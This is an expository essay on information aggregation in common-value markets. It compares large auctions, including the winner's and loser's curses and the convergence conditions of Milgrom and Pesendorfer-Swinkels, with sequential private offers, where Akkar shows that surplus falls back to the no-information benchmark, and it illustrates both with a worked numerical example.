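# Whether Many Buyers with Noisy Signals Reveal the Common Value of an Asset

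## The asset, the buyers' signals and the two benchmarks

Economists say a market aggregates information when its outcome reveals what its participants would know if they pooled their private evidence. Friedrich Hayek gave the idea its classic form in 1945, arguing that each trader knows something that others can easily learn only through prices and trading. Vives (2007), in *Aggregation of information in simple market mechanisms*, tests for aggregation by asking whether the market produces the outcome its participants would have reached by sharing their private information.

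A small example contains most of the difficulty. A seller owns one asset, which is worth 1 to any buyer if its quality is High and 0 if it is Low. Nobody knows the quality, and High and Low are initially equally likely. Each of many potential buyers has separately examined the asset and reached a verdict, good or bad, that is right with probability 0.8. Each buyer sees only her own verdict and decides alone whether to buy, or how much to bid. Does the price, or the fact that somebody bought, reveal the quality? Are the buyers and the seller, taken together, better off than if nobody had examined the asset?

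Whether many buyers' noisy signals reveal the asset's common value depends on how the seller reaches the buyers. In a large auction the price can come close to the true value, but if the seller approaches buyers privately, one after another, the outcome can be no better than if the buyers had no signals.

The asset has a common value, meaning that it is worth the same to every buyer. *Improvements to Auction Theory and Inventions of New Auction Formats* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of an oil lease, where several companies bid for the right to drill. The oil in the ground is the same whoever wins, so the companies' estimates differ only because each company's experts run their own seismic tests. A painting that a buyer wants purely for her own wall has a private value, and she learns nothing about what it is worth to her from other bidders' opinions. Most real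 sales combine common and private values. In the pure common-value case, which the economist Robert Wilson first analysed in the 1960s, buyers' valuations differ only because their evidence differs.

### The evidence each buyer holds

Before seeing any signals, everyone assigns the same prior probability ρ to High quality, with ρ = 0.5 in the running case. Everyone also knows the seller's reservation price c, the lowest price the seller will accept. Two values of c, 0.2 and 0.6, will recur. Buyers value a High asset at 1 and a Low asset at 0, while the seller values either at c. Since c lies between 0 and 1, a sale creates value only if quality is High.

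An experiment is the random process that gives a buyer her private evidence, and a signal is its result. The models assume that, once the quality is fixed, the buyers' signals are independent, so one buyer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If a hundred buyers read the same flawed survey of the oil field, their signals together would be no more informative than one.

The easiest way to handle such evidence is with odds, the probability of High divided by the probability of Low. A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the signal is when quality is High than when it is Low. Bayes' rule then becomes a single multiplication:

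odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio.

The signals that are right with probability 0.8 come from an example in Akkar (2025), *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, which studies sellers who visit buyers one at a time. A good signal has likelihood ratio 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a bad one 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The prior odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the odds are 4 after a good signal, a probability of 4/5, and 1/4 after a bad one, a probability of 1/5.

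The reservation price can also be written in terms of odds. Paying c is worthwhile when the probability of High exceeds c, or equivalently when the odds of High exceed c/(1 − c). That threshold is 1/4 when c is 0.2 and 1.5 when c is 0.6. A buyer with only the prior and a good signal therefore pays either price. With a bad signal she refuses to pay 0.6, but at 0.2 her odds exactly equal the threshold, so she is indifferent. This coincidence produces odd results in some of the calculations below.

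The top likelihood ratio, ℓ, is the likelihood ratio of the most favourable signal a buyer can receive. In the running case ℓ is 4, however many buyers there are. Signals are bounded if ℓ is finite, as it is here, and unbounded if good news can be arbitrarily strong, so that ℓ is infinite. For example, suppose each buyer's reading is the asset's value plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio of a reading x is then e^(x − 1/2), which is about 12 for a reading of 3 and about 245 for a reading of 6. It grows without limit as x rises, though such high readings are very rare. If an experiment has only finitely many possible signals, ℓ can be infinite only if one of them never occurs for a Low asset. In Akkar's example, a High asset produces the favourable signal three times in four and a Low asset never does.

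Here "unbounded" means that good news can be arbitrarily strong, whether or not bad news can be. Good news is what matters in the sale of a single asset, because favourable signals lead people to buy and to bid high. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), which covers people who learn from watching one another's choices, uses "unbounded" only for experiments in which both good and bad news can be arbitrarily strong, and notes that some experiments are then neither bounded nor unbounded.

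### What the signals would settle together

Because the signals are independent, each good one multiplies the odds that the asset is good by 4, and each bad one divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, g good signals and b bad ones give odds of 4^(g − b), so the best guess is whatever the majority of signals indicates.

If a clerk counted the buyers' verdicts and went with the majority, the clerk would be right with probability 0.8 given one verdict and 0.988 given 11. With 101 verdicts, the majority would be wrong about eight times in a trillion. These probabilities are calculated directly from the binomial distribution. A High asset would typically draw about 81 good verdicts and 20 bad ones, a lead of 61, and the odds of High would then be 4^61, a number with 37 digits.

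Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, trace this reasoning to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 asked how a jury's chance of a correct verdict changes as jurors join it. Condorcet's jurors vote sincerely, each reporting what the evidence suggests to him. Buyers have no duty to report their signals, and a buyer with a good signal has a reason to hide it, because revealing it could raise the price he pays.

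A market does not keep the clerk's tally of signals. As Di Tillio and his co-authors stress, when bidders with better signals bid more, the price in an auction depends on a single signal of a given rank, such as the second-highest, and shows only that most of the others were lower. A seller who goes from door to door leaves even less of a record, just some number of refusals that nobody else sees and then perhaps a yes. In the running case, the buyers' signals together are overwhelming evidence of the asset's value, and the difficulty is entirely that each buyer acts on her own signal while guessing at the rest.

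### Surplus and its two benchmarks

Economists measure the loss from guessing by comparing total surplus, the expected gain from trade. Selling a High asset adds 1 − c, selling a Low one subtracts c, and no sale adds nothing. The price drops out because it only moves money between buyer and seller.

If everyone knew the quality, High assets would always sell and Low ones never would. A High asset comes along with probability ρ, so surplus in this full-information benchmark is

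ρ(1 − c).

If buyers had only the prior, they would have to treat every asset alike. Selling all of them yields ρ(1 − c) − (1 − ρ)c, which simplifies to ρ − c, and selling none yields 0. The no-information benchmark is whichever is larger:

max(0, ρ − c).

With ρ at 0.5 and c at 0.2, full information gives 0.4 and no information gives 0.3. At c = 0.6 the figures are 0.2 and 0. The gaps, 0.1 and 0.2, are the value of knowing the quality perfectly. When the seller wants only 0.2, uninformed buyers buy everything, so knowing the quality helps by preventing the sale of Low assets. When he wants 0.6, they buy nothing, so it helps by allowing the sale of High ones.

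The two middle rows of this table are calculations for the running case. The first is for a buyer who has only her own signal and no rivals, and the second is for a buyer who sees 11 pooled signals.

| Who knows what | Surplus at c = 0.2 | Surplus at c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a signal | 0.3 | 0 |
| One buyer, one signal | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| One buyer, 11 pooled signals | 0.394 | 0.194 |
| Everyone knows the quality | 0.4 | 0.2 |

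Pooling eleven signals is already enough to capture nearly all of the available value. At c = 0.2, a lone buyer's signal is worth nothing to her because, as noted above, she is willing to pay even after a bad signal.

Akkar proves that the benchmarks also bound what a market of private offers can achieve in equilibrium, where each buyer's rule for accepting is her best reply to everyone else's. The upper bound is immediate. For the lower bound, surplus never drops below 0 because buyers can always refuse. If ρ exceeds c, selling every asset would yield ρ − c. Suppose surplus were lower than that. The shortfall could only come from assets that every buyer turns down, and those assets would have to be worth more than c on average. Any buyer could then gain by accepting whenever the seller called, so refusing would not be a best reply. Private signals therefore cannot leave the market worse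 off than if no buyer had a signal, though this argument does not show whether they leave it better off.

### Three things that can count as success

In the literature, "the market works" can mean at least three different things, and results about one are often quoted as if they were about another.

Revealing the value can mean three things. The first is that the price reveals it. Milgrom (1979), *A Convergence Theorem for Competitive Bidding with Differential Information*, uses this sense and gives the exact condition under which the winning bid converges to the object's value as the number of bidders grows. The second is that the fact of trade reveals the value, so you learn the quality by seeing whether the asset sold. In Akkar's model nothing else could reveal it, since every sale takes place at the same reservation price. The third is that surplus reaches the full-information level,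 which concerns who ends up holding the asset and not, directly, what an onlooker could learn.

A sale can preserve all the surplus even when its price reveals nothing about the asset's value. The Swedish Academy observes that any auction of a pure common-value object is trivially efficient, because it always gives the object to someone who values it as much as anyone does. This assumes that the object should be sold, which is true in the running case when c is 0. Both benchmarks then equal 0.5, and the seller could post a flat, uninformative price of 0.5 without losing any surplus. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2011), in *Search with Adverse Selection*, find something similar in a less contrived setting, where a customer with a cheap or an expensive repair job searches for a provider. A deal always goes through, so the only waste is the cost of searching. When the providers' signals are very weak,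 customers hardly search and almost no surplus is lost, yet both kinds of customer pay the same price. With a reservation price strictly between 0 and 1, selling a Low asset destroys value, so a sale is no longer always efficient.

Trade and surplus are more closely tied. Surplus can equal ρ(1 − c) only if High assets always sell and Low ones never do, in which case a sale proves that the asset is High. Otherwise they diverge, as Akkar's example shows. Take c = 0.6 and a large number of buyers, visited in random order, who can't tell how many others have already refused. In equilibrium, a buyer with a bad signal always refuses and one with a good signal accepts only some of the time. Akkar reports that a High asset then finds a buyer with probability 0.95 and a Low one with probability 0.63. Solving the model's equilibrium condition directly for a very large market gives 0.99 and 0.66, but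 the ratio, which is what matters, is about 1.5 in both cases.

An onlooker who sees the sale should multiply the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability of High from 0.5 to 0.6. Seeing no sale is more informative, because the probability then falls to 0.11 on Akkar's figures and to about 0.04 on the recalculated ones. When there is a sale, the buyer pays 0.6, which is exactly what the asset is worth on average. Total surplus is 0, no better than if every signal had been thrown away, whereas full information would have produced 0.2.

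### The winner's curse and adverse selection

Both of the obstacles that stand between a buyer's signal and a good decision come from what other buyers know.

The winner of an auction learns that the other bidders' signals were less favourable than her own. This bad news is called the winner's curse. A bidder who ignores it tends to overpay, so a careful bidder chooses her bid as if she already knew she had won.

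In a market of private offers, buyers refuse a seller with a Low asset more often, so that seller approaches more of them. Adverse selection is the resulting bad news about the asset that a buyer gets from being approached. A buyer who understands this lowers her estimate of the asset's value before considering her own signal, and the lowered estimate is her interim belief.

The winner of an auction had the best signal of all the bidders. A buyer approached in sequence had only the first acceptable signal, and the buyers whom the seller never reached might have had better or worse ones. Lauermann and Wolinsky nevertheless find that the winner's curse is more severe in their model when the seller approaches buyers in sequence. An auctioneer commits to a fixed set of bidders and must accept their signals, whereas a seller who searches can continue until a buyer has a favourable signal, and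 a seller who knows the asset is bad has a strong reason to do so.

In the running case, if a buyer with a good signal knew that one earlier buyer had refused because of a bad signal, her odds would fall from 4 back to 1, too low for her to buy from a seller who wants 0.6. Two such refusals would lower her odds to 1/4, at which she would just break even buying from a seller who wants 0.2. In fact, she knows only that the seller has come to her.

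## Why large auctions can reveal the value

Bidders in an auction all bid at the same time and know how many rivals they have, so they don't have to guess how many others have already turned the asset down. Each can work out in advance what winning would imply about everyone else's signals. Robert Wilson showed in 1977 that under these conditions the winning bid can approach the asset's true value as the number of bidders grows, even though each bidder has only one noisy signal.

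The results in this section concern a seller who accepts whatever price the bidding produces. They can fail if the seller sets a reserve price. In *Market Selection and the Information Content of Prices*, Atakan and Ekmekci (2021) study two auctions held side by side and find that the one with a positive reserve price fails to aggregate information.

### One object and the highest signal

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Economists usually study the symmetric equilibrium, in which all bidders follow the same rule and a higher signal always leads to a higher bid. The bidder with the highest signal therefore wins, and anyone who knows the rule can work out her signal from the winning bid, but not the other bidders' signals. So the price reveals the value if and only if the highest of the n signals does.

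*Revisiting the convergence theorem for competitive bidding in common value auctions* (Lee and Kim, 2022) distinguishes two results about the winning bid as the number of bidders grows. Wilson proved that the bid converges to the asset's value almost surely, under particular assumptions about the signals. Milgrom proved convergence in probability, meaning that the chance of a gap of any given size between the bid and the value shrinks to zero, and found the necessary and sufficient condition on the signals. When the value can only be High or Low, the condition is that signals are unbounded at the top, meaning that there is no limit to how strongly a signal can favor High over Low, though no signal has to prove that the value is High.

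Suppose a High asset is 1,000 times more likely than a Low one to produce a signal above some threshold. Even if such signals are very rare, with enough bidders a High asset produces five of them on average, while a Low asset produces 0.005. At least one bidder's signal then exceeds the threshold 99.3% of the time if the asset is High and 0.5% of the time if it is Low, so the highest signal alone nearly reveals the value. If signals are unbounded, there is always a threshold with an even larger ratio. If ℓ is 4, the ratio is at most four at any threshold. When a High asset produces five signals above a threshold on average, a Low asset produces at least 1.25, so at least one signal usually exceeds the threshold in either case.

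Even if the highest signal reveals the value, bidders shade their bids, so we also need to show that the price approaches the value that signal implies. Kremer and Skrzypacz give a short argument for this in *Information Aggregation and the Information Content of Order Statistics*. The winner never bids more than the object's average value given that her signal is the highest, because she would lose money. As the number of bidders grows, competition drives their combined profit to zero, so the average price approaches the average value. Since the price never exceeds the conditional value and the two have the same average in the limit, the gap between them must vanish. Kremer (2002), in *Information Aggregation in Common Value Auctions*, uses a similar argument to compare first-price auctions with second-price ones, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

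Milgrom's condition determines whether the price converges to the value as the number of bidders grows, but convergence can be very slow. In the earlier example, where the readings have bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1, the winning bid must eventually reveal the quality. Suppose an onlooker starts from even odds and guesses High or Low from the highest reading alone. By direct calculation, she is wrong 31% of the time with one bidder, 11% with 100, about 4% with 10,000, and still nearly 2% with a million. Someone who could pool the readings would do equally well with 18 of them.

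### What remains when good news is bounded

The running example has only two verdicts, good and bad, so in a large auction many bidders would tie for the best signal. A finer signal with the same ℓ avoids the ties. Let each bidder's signal x lie between 0 and 1, and let the probability that it is at most x be

F_L(x) = x if the asset is Low, and F_H(x) = x⁴ if it is High.

If the asset is Low, each bidder's signal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If it is High, the signal is distributed like the largest of four independent uniform draws, so it tends to be closer to 1. The likelihood ratio of High to Low for a signal x is therefore 4x³, which reaches its maximum of 4 at x = 1.

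With n bidders, the highest signal is at most x with probability xⁿ if the asset is Low and x⁴ⁿ if it is High. Dividing one density by the other gives a likelihood ratio of 4x³ⁿ for the highest signal. It helps to write t = −n ln x, which measures how far the highest signal falls short of 1, scaled up by the number of bidders. Then

odds after seeing the winning signal = prior odds × 4e^(−3t),

where t follows an exponential distribution with rate 1 if the asset is Low and rate 4 if it is High. On average, t is 1 for a Low asset and 1/4 for a High one.

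This formula does not depend on the number of bidders, so the best of a million signals is exactly as informative as one bidder's only signal.

When the prior odds are even, the odds cannot exceed 4 because t cannot be negative, so the winning bid in a very large auction cannot exceed 0.8. The calculated average price is about 0.65 for a High asset and 0.35 for a Low one. Prices can fall close to 0 because t can be large. About 30% of Low assets sell for less than 0.1, compared with fewer than 1% of High ones. An onlooker who guesses High whenever the price exceeds 0.5 is wrong 26% of the time, whereas pooling 101 verdicts would leave an error of about eight in a trillion.

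The pattern isn't peculiar to this example. Di Tillio and colleagues work out what the highest signal converges to whenever good news is bounded, and for two qualities their result implies that the winning signal multiplies the prior odds by

ℓe^(−(ℓ−1)t),

with t exponential at rate 1 if the asset is Low and rate ℓ if it is High. This formula also shows that the line between bounded and unbounded signals is less sharp in practice than in the theorem. If ℓ is 100, the onlooker's error in the limit is just under 3%, which is better than 10,000 bidders manage with bell-curve noise. Akkar likewise notes that the winning bid in a large auction may approximate the value well even when good news is bounded.

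The highest signal is close to 1 in every large auction, but the price still depends on the asset's quality when signals are bounded. Kremer and Skrzypacz show this with an argument about profits. Suppose the price settled at the asset's average value whatever its quality. A bidder with a signal close to 1 would estimate the asset's value to be well above average, so she could bid slightly more than that price and make a profit that did not shrink as the auction grew. Competition should eliminate such profits, so the price must depend on quality.

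### Many objects and the loser's curse

*The Loser's Curse and Information Aggregation in Common Value Auctions* (Pesendorfer and Swinkels, 1997) analyses an auction of k identical objects. The k highest bidders each get one object and pay the highest losing bid, so the price depends on the (k + 1)th highest signal.

A lower-ranked signal is better evidence. If the fifth-highest signal is close to 1, four others are even closer, and each of the five favours High by a factor of about 4. This table shows the calculated effect in the worked example, in the limit of many bidders and with even prior odds.

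| Rank of the signal that sets the price | Highest price possible | Onlooker's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.8 | 26% |
| 2nd | 0.94 | 18% |
| 5th | 0.999 | 6.6% |
| 10th | 0.999999 | 1.6% |

Kremer and Skrzypacz prove that, in the limit, each rank is more informative than the one above it. In their simulation with 1,000 signals and ℓ = 2, estimates of the value based on the highest signal overlap heavily between the two states, while estimates based on the fifth-highest are much more clearly separated. Di Tillio and colleagues strengthen the result by showing that the lower of two high ranks is at least as useful for any decision, and that the remaining uncertainty disappears as one moves down the ranks.

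Pesendorfer and Swinkels prove that the price converges to the true value if and only if both the number of objects and the number of losing bidders grow without limit. The signals can be arbitrarily weak, as long as they carry some information about the value. *On the Asymptotic Distribution of the Transaction Price in a Clock Model* (Hong, Paarsch and Xu, 2012) describes a large supply as a substitute for the strong signals that Wilson's and Milgrom's results require.

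The loser's curse explains how the bidding produces this. A bidder who just misses out learns that at least k rivals had better signals than hers, so the object is probably worth more than she thought, and she may regret not bidding higher. This is the opposite of the winner's curse, and with many objects a careful bidder has to allow for both. Her bid matters only when it is at the margin between winning and losing, so she should bid the object's expected value in that case. In the equilibrium that Milgrom found, a bidder with signal s therefore bids the expected value of the object assuming that the kth and (k + 1)th highest signals both equal s.

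Suppose that 101 bidders compete for 50 objects in the worked example. Judging only by her own signal, a bidder would put the probability of High at 0.58 if the signal is 0.70 and at 0.63 if it is 0.75. Her equilibrium bids at those signals are about 0.0007 and 0.9992. The bids differ so much because a marginal bidder assumes that about half of all signals are lower than hers. With a signal of 0.75, she expects 75% of signals to be lower if the asset is Low and 32% if it is High, and half is closer to 32%. With a signal of 0.70, she expects 70% and 24%, and half is closer to 70%. Across a hundred bidders, these small differences in fit add up to overwhelming evidence, so bids switch from almost 0 to almost 1 at a signal of about 0.72.

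The price is the bid of the bidder with the middle signal. That signal is typically about 0.50 for a Low asset and 0.84 for a High one, and it falls on the wrong side of 0.72 in fewer than one in 100,000 auctions. If the same 101 people bid for a single object, an onlooker judging by the winning signal would be wrong in about one auction in four.

This result requires some bidders to bid far above their own estimates. A bidder who thinks the asset is worth 0.63 has to bid 0.9992, trusting that everyone else will follow the same rule and that the price will be near zero if the asset is Low.

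### How fast the price converges

Hong and Shum (2004), in *Rates of information aggregation in common value auctions*, measure how quickly the price approaches the value when n bidders compete for k objects and both numbers grow. In the setting of Pesendorfer and Swinkels, the rate is proportional to √k, so halving the typical error takes four times as many objects. Under Wilson's assumptions, the rate is proportional to n/√k, so for a given number of bidders the price converges faster when there are fewer objects. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 bidders the two rates are 10 and 1,000 for 100 objects, and 71 and 141 for 5,000 objects.

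Uniform noise, which spreads readings evenly over a band around the value, suggests why large auctions can reveal it. The band's upper edge moves with the value, and the highest of n readings lies within roughly 1/n of that edge. The kth-highest reading has a scatter of roughly √k/n, so with such signals the seller gets the most precise price by selling very few objects. If good news is bounded, meaning that no reading is arbitrarily strong evidence of a high value, the top of the ranking has no such edge, and the price can be precise only if many bidders outbid the marginal one.

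These rates apply to sealed bids. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only k bidders are left, and the others reveal their signals by dropping out publicly. Hong and Shum find that the rate in this format is proportional to n under Wilson's assumptions and to √n under those of Pesendorfer and Swinkels, so it no longer depends on the number of objects. Hong, Paarsch and Xu prove that when the numbers of objects and bidders grow together, the final price is approximately normally distributed around the true value, with a smaller variance than in a sealed-bid auction.

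Their formula makes the final price depend on the signals of all the losers. When a single object is sold, that means every signal but the winner's, so a large ascending auction should reveal the value even if ℓ is only 4. Bounded signals are an obstacle with sealed bids because a single bid carries so little of the evidence. The advantage of an ascending auction may not be worth much to a seller, though. When Hong and his co-authors fitted their model to an auction of taxi licence plates in Shenzhen, they estimated that sealed bids would have raised nearly as much money. The estimate assumes that the bidders followed the model's equilibrium, so it isn't evidence that they did.

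### One theorem for every rank

Di Tillio and colleagues derive the single-object and many-object results from one theorem, although the two results look rather different. They treat the price as the k-th highest of n signals and ask when that signal reveals the value as n grows. They assume that higher signals are better news and that different values produce different distributions of signals. Any further assumptions depend on where the k-th highest signal falls in the ranking.

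If the numbers of signals above and below the one that sets the price both grow without limit, the price reveals the value without further conditions. Sampling noise averages out, so a signal of middling rank settles near a fixed percentile of its distribution, and the signal at that percentile is higher when the value is higher. If the number of objects stays bounded, the price depends on one of the few highest signals and reveals the value only if good news can be arbitrarily strong, which is Milgrom's condition. If the number of losers stays bounded, the price depends on one of the few lowest signals and reveals the value only if bad news can be arbitrarily strong.

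The shape of the noise in the bidders' readings determines which of these cases apply. In the table, "yes" means the price reveals the value in the limit.

| Noise added to the value | Few objects, many losers | Many objects, many losers | Many objects, few losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic | No | Yes | No |
| Exponential | No | Yes | Yes |

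Logistic noise looks much like a bell curve but has thicker tails, which is enough to change the outcome. If the value is 0 or 1 and the noise has a scale of 1, no reading moves the odds by more than a factor of e (about 2.72) in either direction. Exponential noise with the same scale can only raise a reading, so a reading below 1 proves that the value isn't 1. But no reading raises the odds that the value is 1 by more than a factor of e.

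The theorem also shows that Pesendorfer and Swinkels's condition is necessary as well as sufficient only because their signals are bounded in both directions. With normal noise, selling a single object is enough for the price to reveal the value.

When a government sells thousands of identical bonds to thousands of bidders, the price can reveal the bonds' value without any special condition on the bidders' signals. For a single oil lease, the price reveals the value only if a seismic test can give extraordinarily strong evidence that the lease is valuable. No finite set of readings can verify that a real test meets this condition, because the condition concerns the extreme tail of possible results.

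### Whether one more bidder helps

Sellers and regulators deal with finite auctions, where the practical question is the effect of adding one more bidder. Di Tillio and colleagues compare prices by their accuracy, in the statistician Erich Lehmann's sense. One observation is more accurate than another if a test based on it misses fewer true cases at any given rate of false alarms.

With the number of objects held fixed, they prove that an additional bidder always makes the price more accurate if and only if the function −log F, which they call the cumulative reverse hazard, has a property known as log-supermodularity. For two qualities this means that the ratio

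log F_H(x) / log F_L(x)

increases with x. Roughly speaking, the gap between High and Low has to become more pronounced towards the top of the range, where a larger auction looks for its winner. The condition extends one that the same three economists published in 2021 for the highest signal alone. In the worked example the ratio is 4 at every x, which is the borderline case, and so the number of bidders dropped out of the calculation.

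Normal and logistic noise both satisfy the condition. With logistic noise, each additional bidder therefore makes the winning bid better evidence of the value, but the price never fully reveals it. If the value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, an onlooker's calculated chance of guessing it wrong from the winning bid falls from 38% with one bidder toward 32% as the number of bidders grows.

Exponential noise has the opposite effect. A Low asset gives a single bidder a reading below 1, which proves it is Low, 63% of the time. The highest of ten readings is below 1 only if all ten are, which happens about 1% of the time. Starting from the same even odds, the onlooker's error rises from 18% with one bidder to the same 32%. The lowest readings are the best evidence, and the highest reading in a larger auction is less likely to be one of them. Adding an object along with each new bidder avoids this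 problem because the price then stays close to the low signals. Di Tillio and colleagues show that no informative signal distribution makes both kinds of expansion harmful throughout.

A more informative price does not always increase surplus. If c is 0, for instance, the asset always sells, whatever the price reveals. In *Competition and Bank Performance*, Riordan (1993) asked whether an additional bidder increases surplus in a first-price common-value auction. Akkar reports that his answer is a sufficient condition involving the ratio f/F under High and Low, where f is the density of a signal and F is the probability of a lower one.

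Accuracy and surplus are linked through the bidder with the highest signal. If the seller refuses any price below c, this bidder bids only if the asset is worth at least c on average, given that nobody has a better signal. The asset therefore sells exactly when the highest signal justifies a sale, so surplus depends on how well that signal alone guides the decision to sell. When another bidder makes the highest signal more accurate, surplus cannot fall. In the worked example, neither accuracy nor surplus changes with the number of bidders. When c is 0.2, surplus is about 0.33, compared with 0.3 under no information and 0.4 under full information. When c is 0.6, it is about 0.06, compared with 0 and 0.2.

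Extra accuracy is also worth nothing if it never changes the decision to sell. Suppose better signals would move an asset's price from 0.70 to 0.75. An onlooker would learn something, but with a reservation price of 0.6, the asset would sell either way.

Riordan's result depends on the winner having the best signal in the market. This assumption fails when the seller makes private offers in sequence, and Akkar finds that extra buyers then raise surplus under a different condition.

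## How private offers in sequence return the market to the prior

Many financial assets are sold through private offers made one after another. *Finding a Good Price in Opaque Over-the-Counter Markets* (Zhu, 2010) describes corporate bond dealers who quote prices by telephone. Each quote expires almost immediately, and no dealer sees the others' offers. Akkar proves that in such markets, adding buyers eventually eliminates the whole benefit of their information unless some signal can prove High quality.

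In the model, the seller visits n buyers in random order and offers each the asset at his reservation price c. The first buyer to accept pays c for it, and if all n refuse, it stays unsold. A buyer knows n, ρ, c and how likely each signal is under High and Low, but not how many others have already refused. Visits cost nothing and take no time. Because the seller receives exactly his reservation price, the buyers keep all the surplus, and it makes no difference whether he knows the quality.

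In equilibrium, each buyer's acceptance rule is a best reply to her interim belief, which she derives by Bayes' rule assuming that all other buyers use the same rule. Akkar proves that such an equilibrium always exists. In it, buyers accept after every signal above some cutoff and may randomise at the cutoff, and the interim belief never exceeds the prior.

### What a buyer learns from a visit

Let a be the probability that a buyer accepts, counting every signal she might receive. It equals a_H if the asset is High and a_L if it is Low. A buyer is equally likely to stand anywhere in the seller's order, so the chance that exactly k buyers are ahead of her is 1/n for each k from 0 to n − 1. The seller reaches her only if all k refuse, which happens with probability (1 − a)^k. Averaging over the n possible places gives a geometric series:

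chance of a visit = (1/n) × [1 + (1 − a) + … + (1 − a)^(n−1)] = (1 − (1 − a)^n) / (na).

Her interim odds are the prior odds multiplied by this chance under High and divided by the same chance under Low. The n cancels, leaving

interim odds = prior odds × (a_L / a_H) × (1 − (1 − a_H)^n) / (1 − (1 − a_L)^n).

Now suppose that buyers accept only their best signal. The ratio a_H/a_L is then ℓ, the top likelihood ratio, so a visit divides a buyer's odds by ℓ and the best signal multiplies them by ℓ again. A buyer who accepts therefore holds

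odds = prior odds × (1 − (1 − a_H)^n) / (1 − (1 − a_L)^n).

The numerator is the probability that a High asset finds a buyer, and the denominator is the same probability for a Low one. If a_H and a_L stay fixed as n grows, both probabilities approach 1 and the odds return to the prior odds.

The running case shows why the cancellation is exact. If there are many buyers and they accept only good signals, a High asset sells after 1.25 visits on average and a Low one after 5. Any particular buyer is therefore four times as likely to be visited if the asset is Low, but she is also four times as likely to get a good signal if it is High. After a visit and a good signal, her odds are still even, as they were at the start.

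If buyers accept offers after several different signals, the same cancellation applies to all acceptances taken together. A buyer with the best signal may still value the asset above the prior, but in a large market the average asset sold is worth no more than the average asset overall.

### Two buyers, two equilibria

A buyer's interim belief depends on how choosy she thinks the other buyers are, and her own choosiness depends on that belief. This can produce more than one equilibrium, as Akkar shows with two buyers, ρ = 0.5 and c = 0.2.

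Suppose first that both buyers accept regardless of their signals. The first buyer the seller visits then buys, so a buyer learns nothing from being visited and the interim belief stays at 0.5. A buyer with a bad signal values the asset at the price, 0.2, so accepting is a best reply. Every asset sells, and surplus is 0.300, the no-information benchmark.

Suppose instead that both accept only a good signal. The seller then visits a given buyer with probability 0.6 if the asset is High and 0.9 if it is Low, and the interim belief drops to 0.4. A bad signal lowers it further to 1/7, or about 0.14, so the buyer refuses. A good signal raises it to about 0.73, so she accepts. A High asset now sells with probability 0.96 and a Low one with probability 0.36, which gives a surplus of

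0.5 × 0.8 × 0.96 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.348.

The first equilibrium relies on a tie at c = 0.2, but multiple equilibria exist without a tie for any reservation price between 1/7 and 0.2. In that range, a buyer with a bad signal strictly prefers to accept if the other buyer accepts everything, and to refuse if the other is selective.

The two equilibria differ only when both buyers have bad signals. The odds of High are then 1/16, so the asset is worth about 0.06 on average. Selling it for 0.2 is a mistake, which the more selective buyers avoid. Both buyers have bad signals 34% of the time, and the sales made then in the less selective equilibrium account for the whole difference of 0.048.

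Akkar generalises the comparison by showing that, of any two equilibrium rules, the more selective one never gives a lower surplus. Any two can be ranked this way because every equilibrium rule is a cutoff rule. To see why the result holds, start from an equilibrium and make buyers slightly readier to accept the best signal they refuse. The change matters only for assets that all n buyers were refusing. If it is small enough, the new sale almost always comes from one buyer who now accepts while the other n − 1 still refuse. But she was already unwilling to buy when she thought between 0 and n − 1 others had refused. If all n − 1 have, the asset is worth even less, so the extra sales lose money. Akkar then shows that once loosening the cutoff has lowered surplus, loosening it further can't recover the loss.

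### What happens as the number of buyers grows

Akkar's Theorem 1 concerns the most selective equilibrium, which gives the highest surplus. If some signal proves that quality is High, surplus eventually rises with the number of buyers and converges to the full-information benchmark, ρ(1 − c). If no signal does, surplus eventually falls or stays flat and converges to the no-information benchmark, max(0, ρ − c). With finitely many possible signals, this condition is the same as Milgrom's for large auctions.

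One more buyer changes the outcome only if all the others refuse and she accepts. Holding the buyers' rule fixed, an asset that n buyers have refused and the next one accepts has odds of

prior odds × ((1 − a_H) / (1 − a_L))^n × the likelihood ratio of her signal.

The middle factor shrinks towards zero as n grows, since refusals are more common for Low assets. If her likelihood ratio cannot exceed a finite ℓ, the product eventually falls below c/(1 − c), and each new buyer after that adds sales that lose money. If her signal proves High quality, earlier refusals don't matter, and each new buyer adds only good sales.

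In the running case with c = 0.2, the odds that an asset is good when only the latest buyer would accept it are 1 for the second buyer, 1/4 for the third and 1/16 for the fourth. The threshold is 1/4, so the second buyer adds surplus, the third adds none and the fourth is the first to reduce it. Accepting only on good signals is the most selective equilibrium here for any number of buyers, which makes it easy to calculate how surplus changes as buyers are added.

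| Buyers | High asset sells | Low asset sells | Value to a buyer who accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.360 | 0.73 | 0.348 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.488 | 0.67 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.60 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.53 | 0.311 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.50 | 0.301 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.300 |

With fifty buyers, almost every Low asset reaches a buyer whose signal is mistakenly good. Together, the buyers have far more evidence than they need to determine the asset's quality, yet surplus is the same as if they had none.

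At c = 0.6, if buyers always accepted after a good signal, their odds would fall from 4 towards 1, below the threshold of 1.5. So they accept after a good signal only some of the time, just often enough to keep the odds at 1.5. They then make no profit on average, and because their profits are the entire surplus, the average surplus is also zero.

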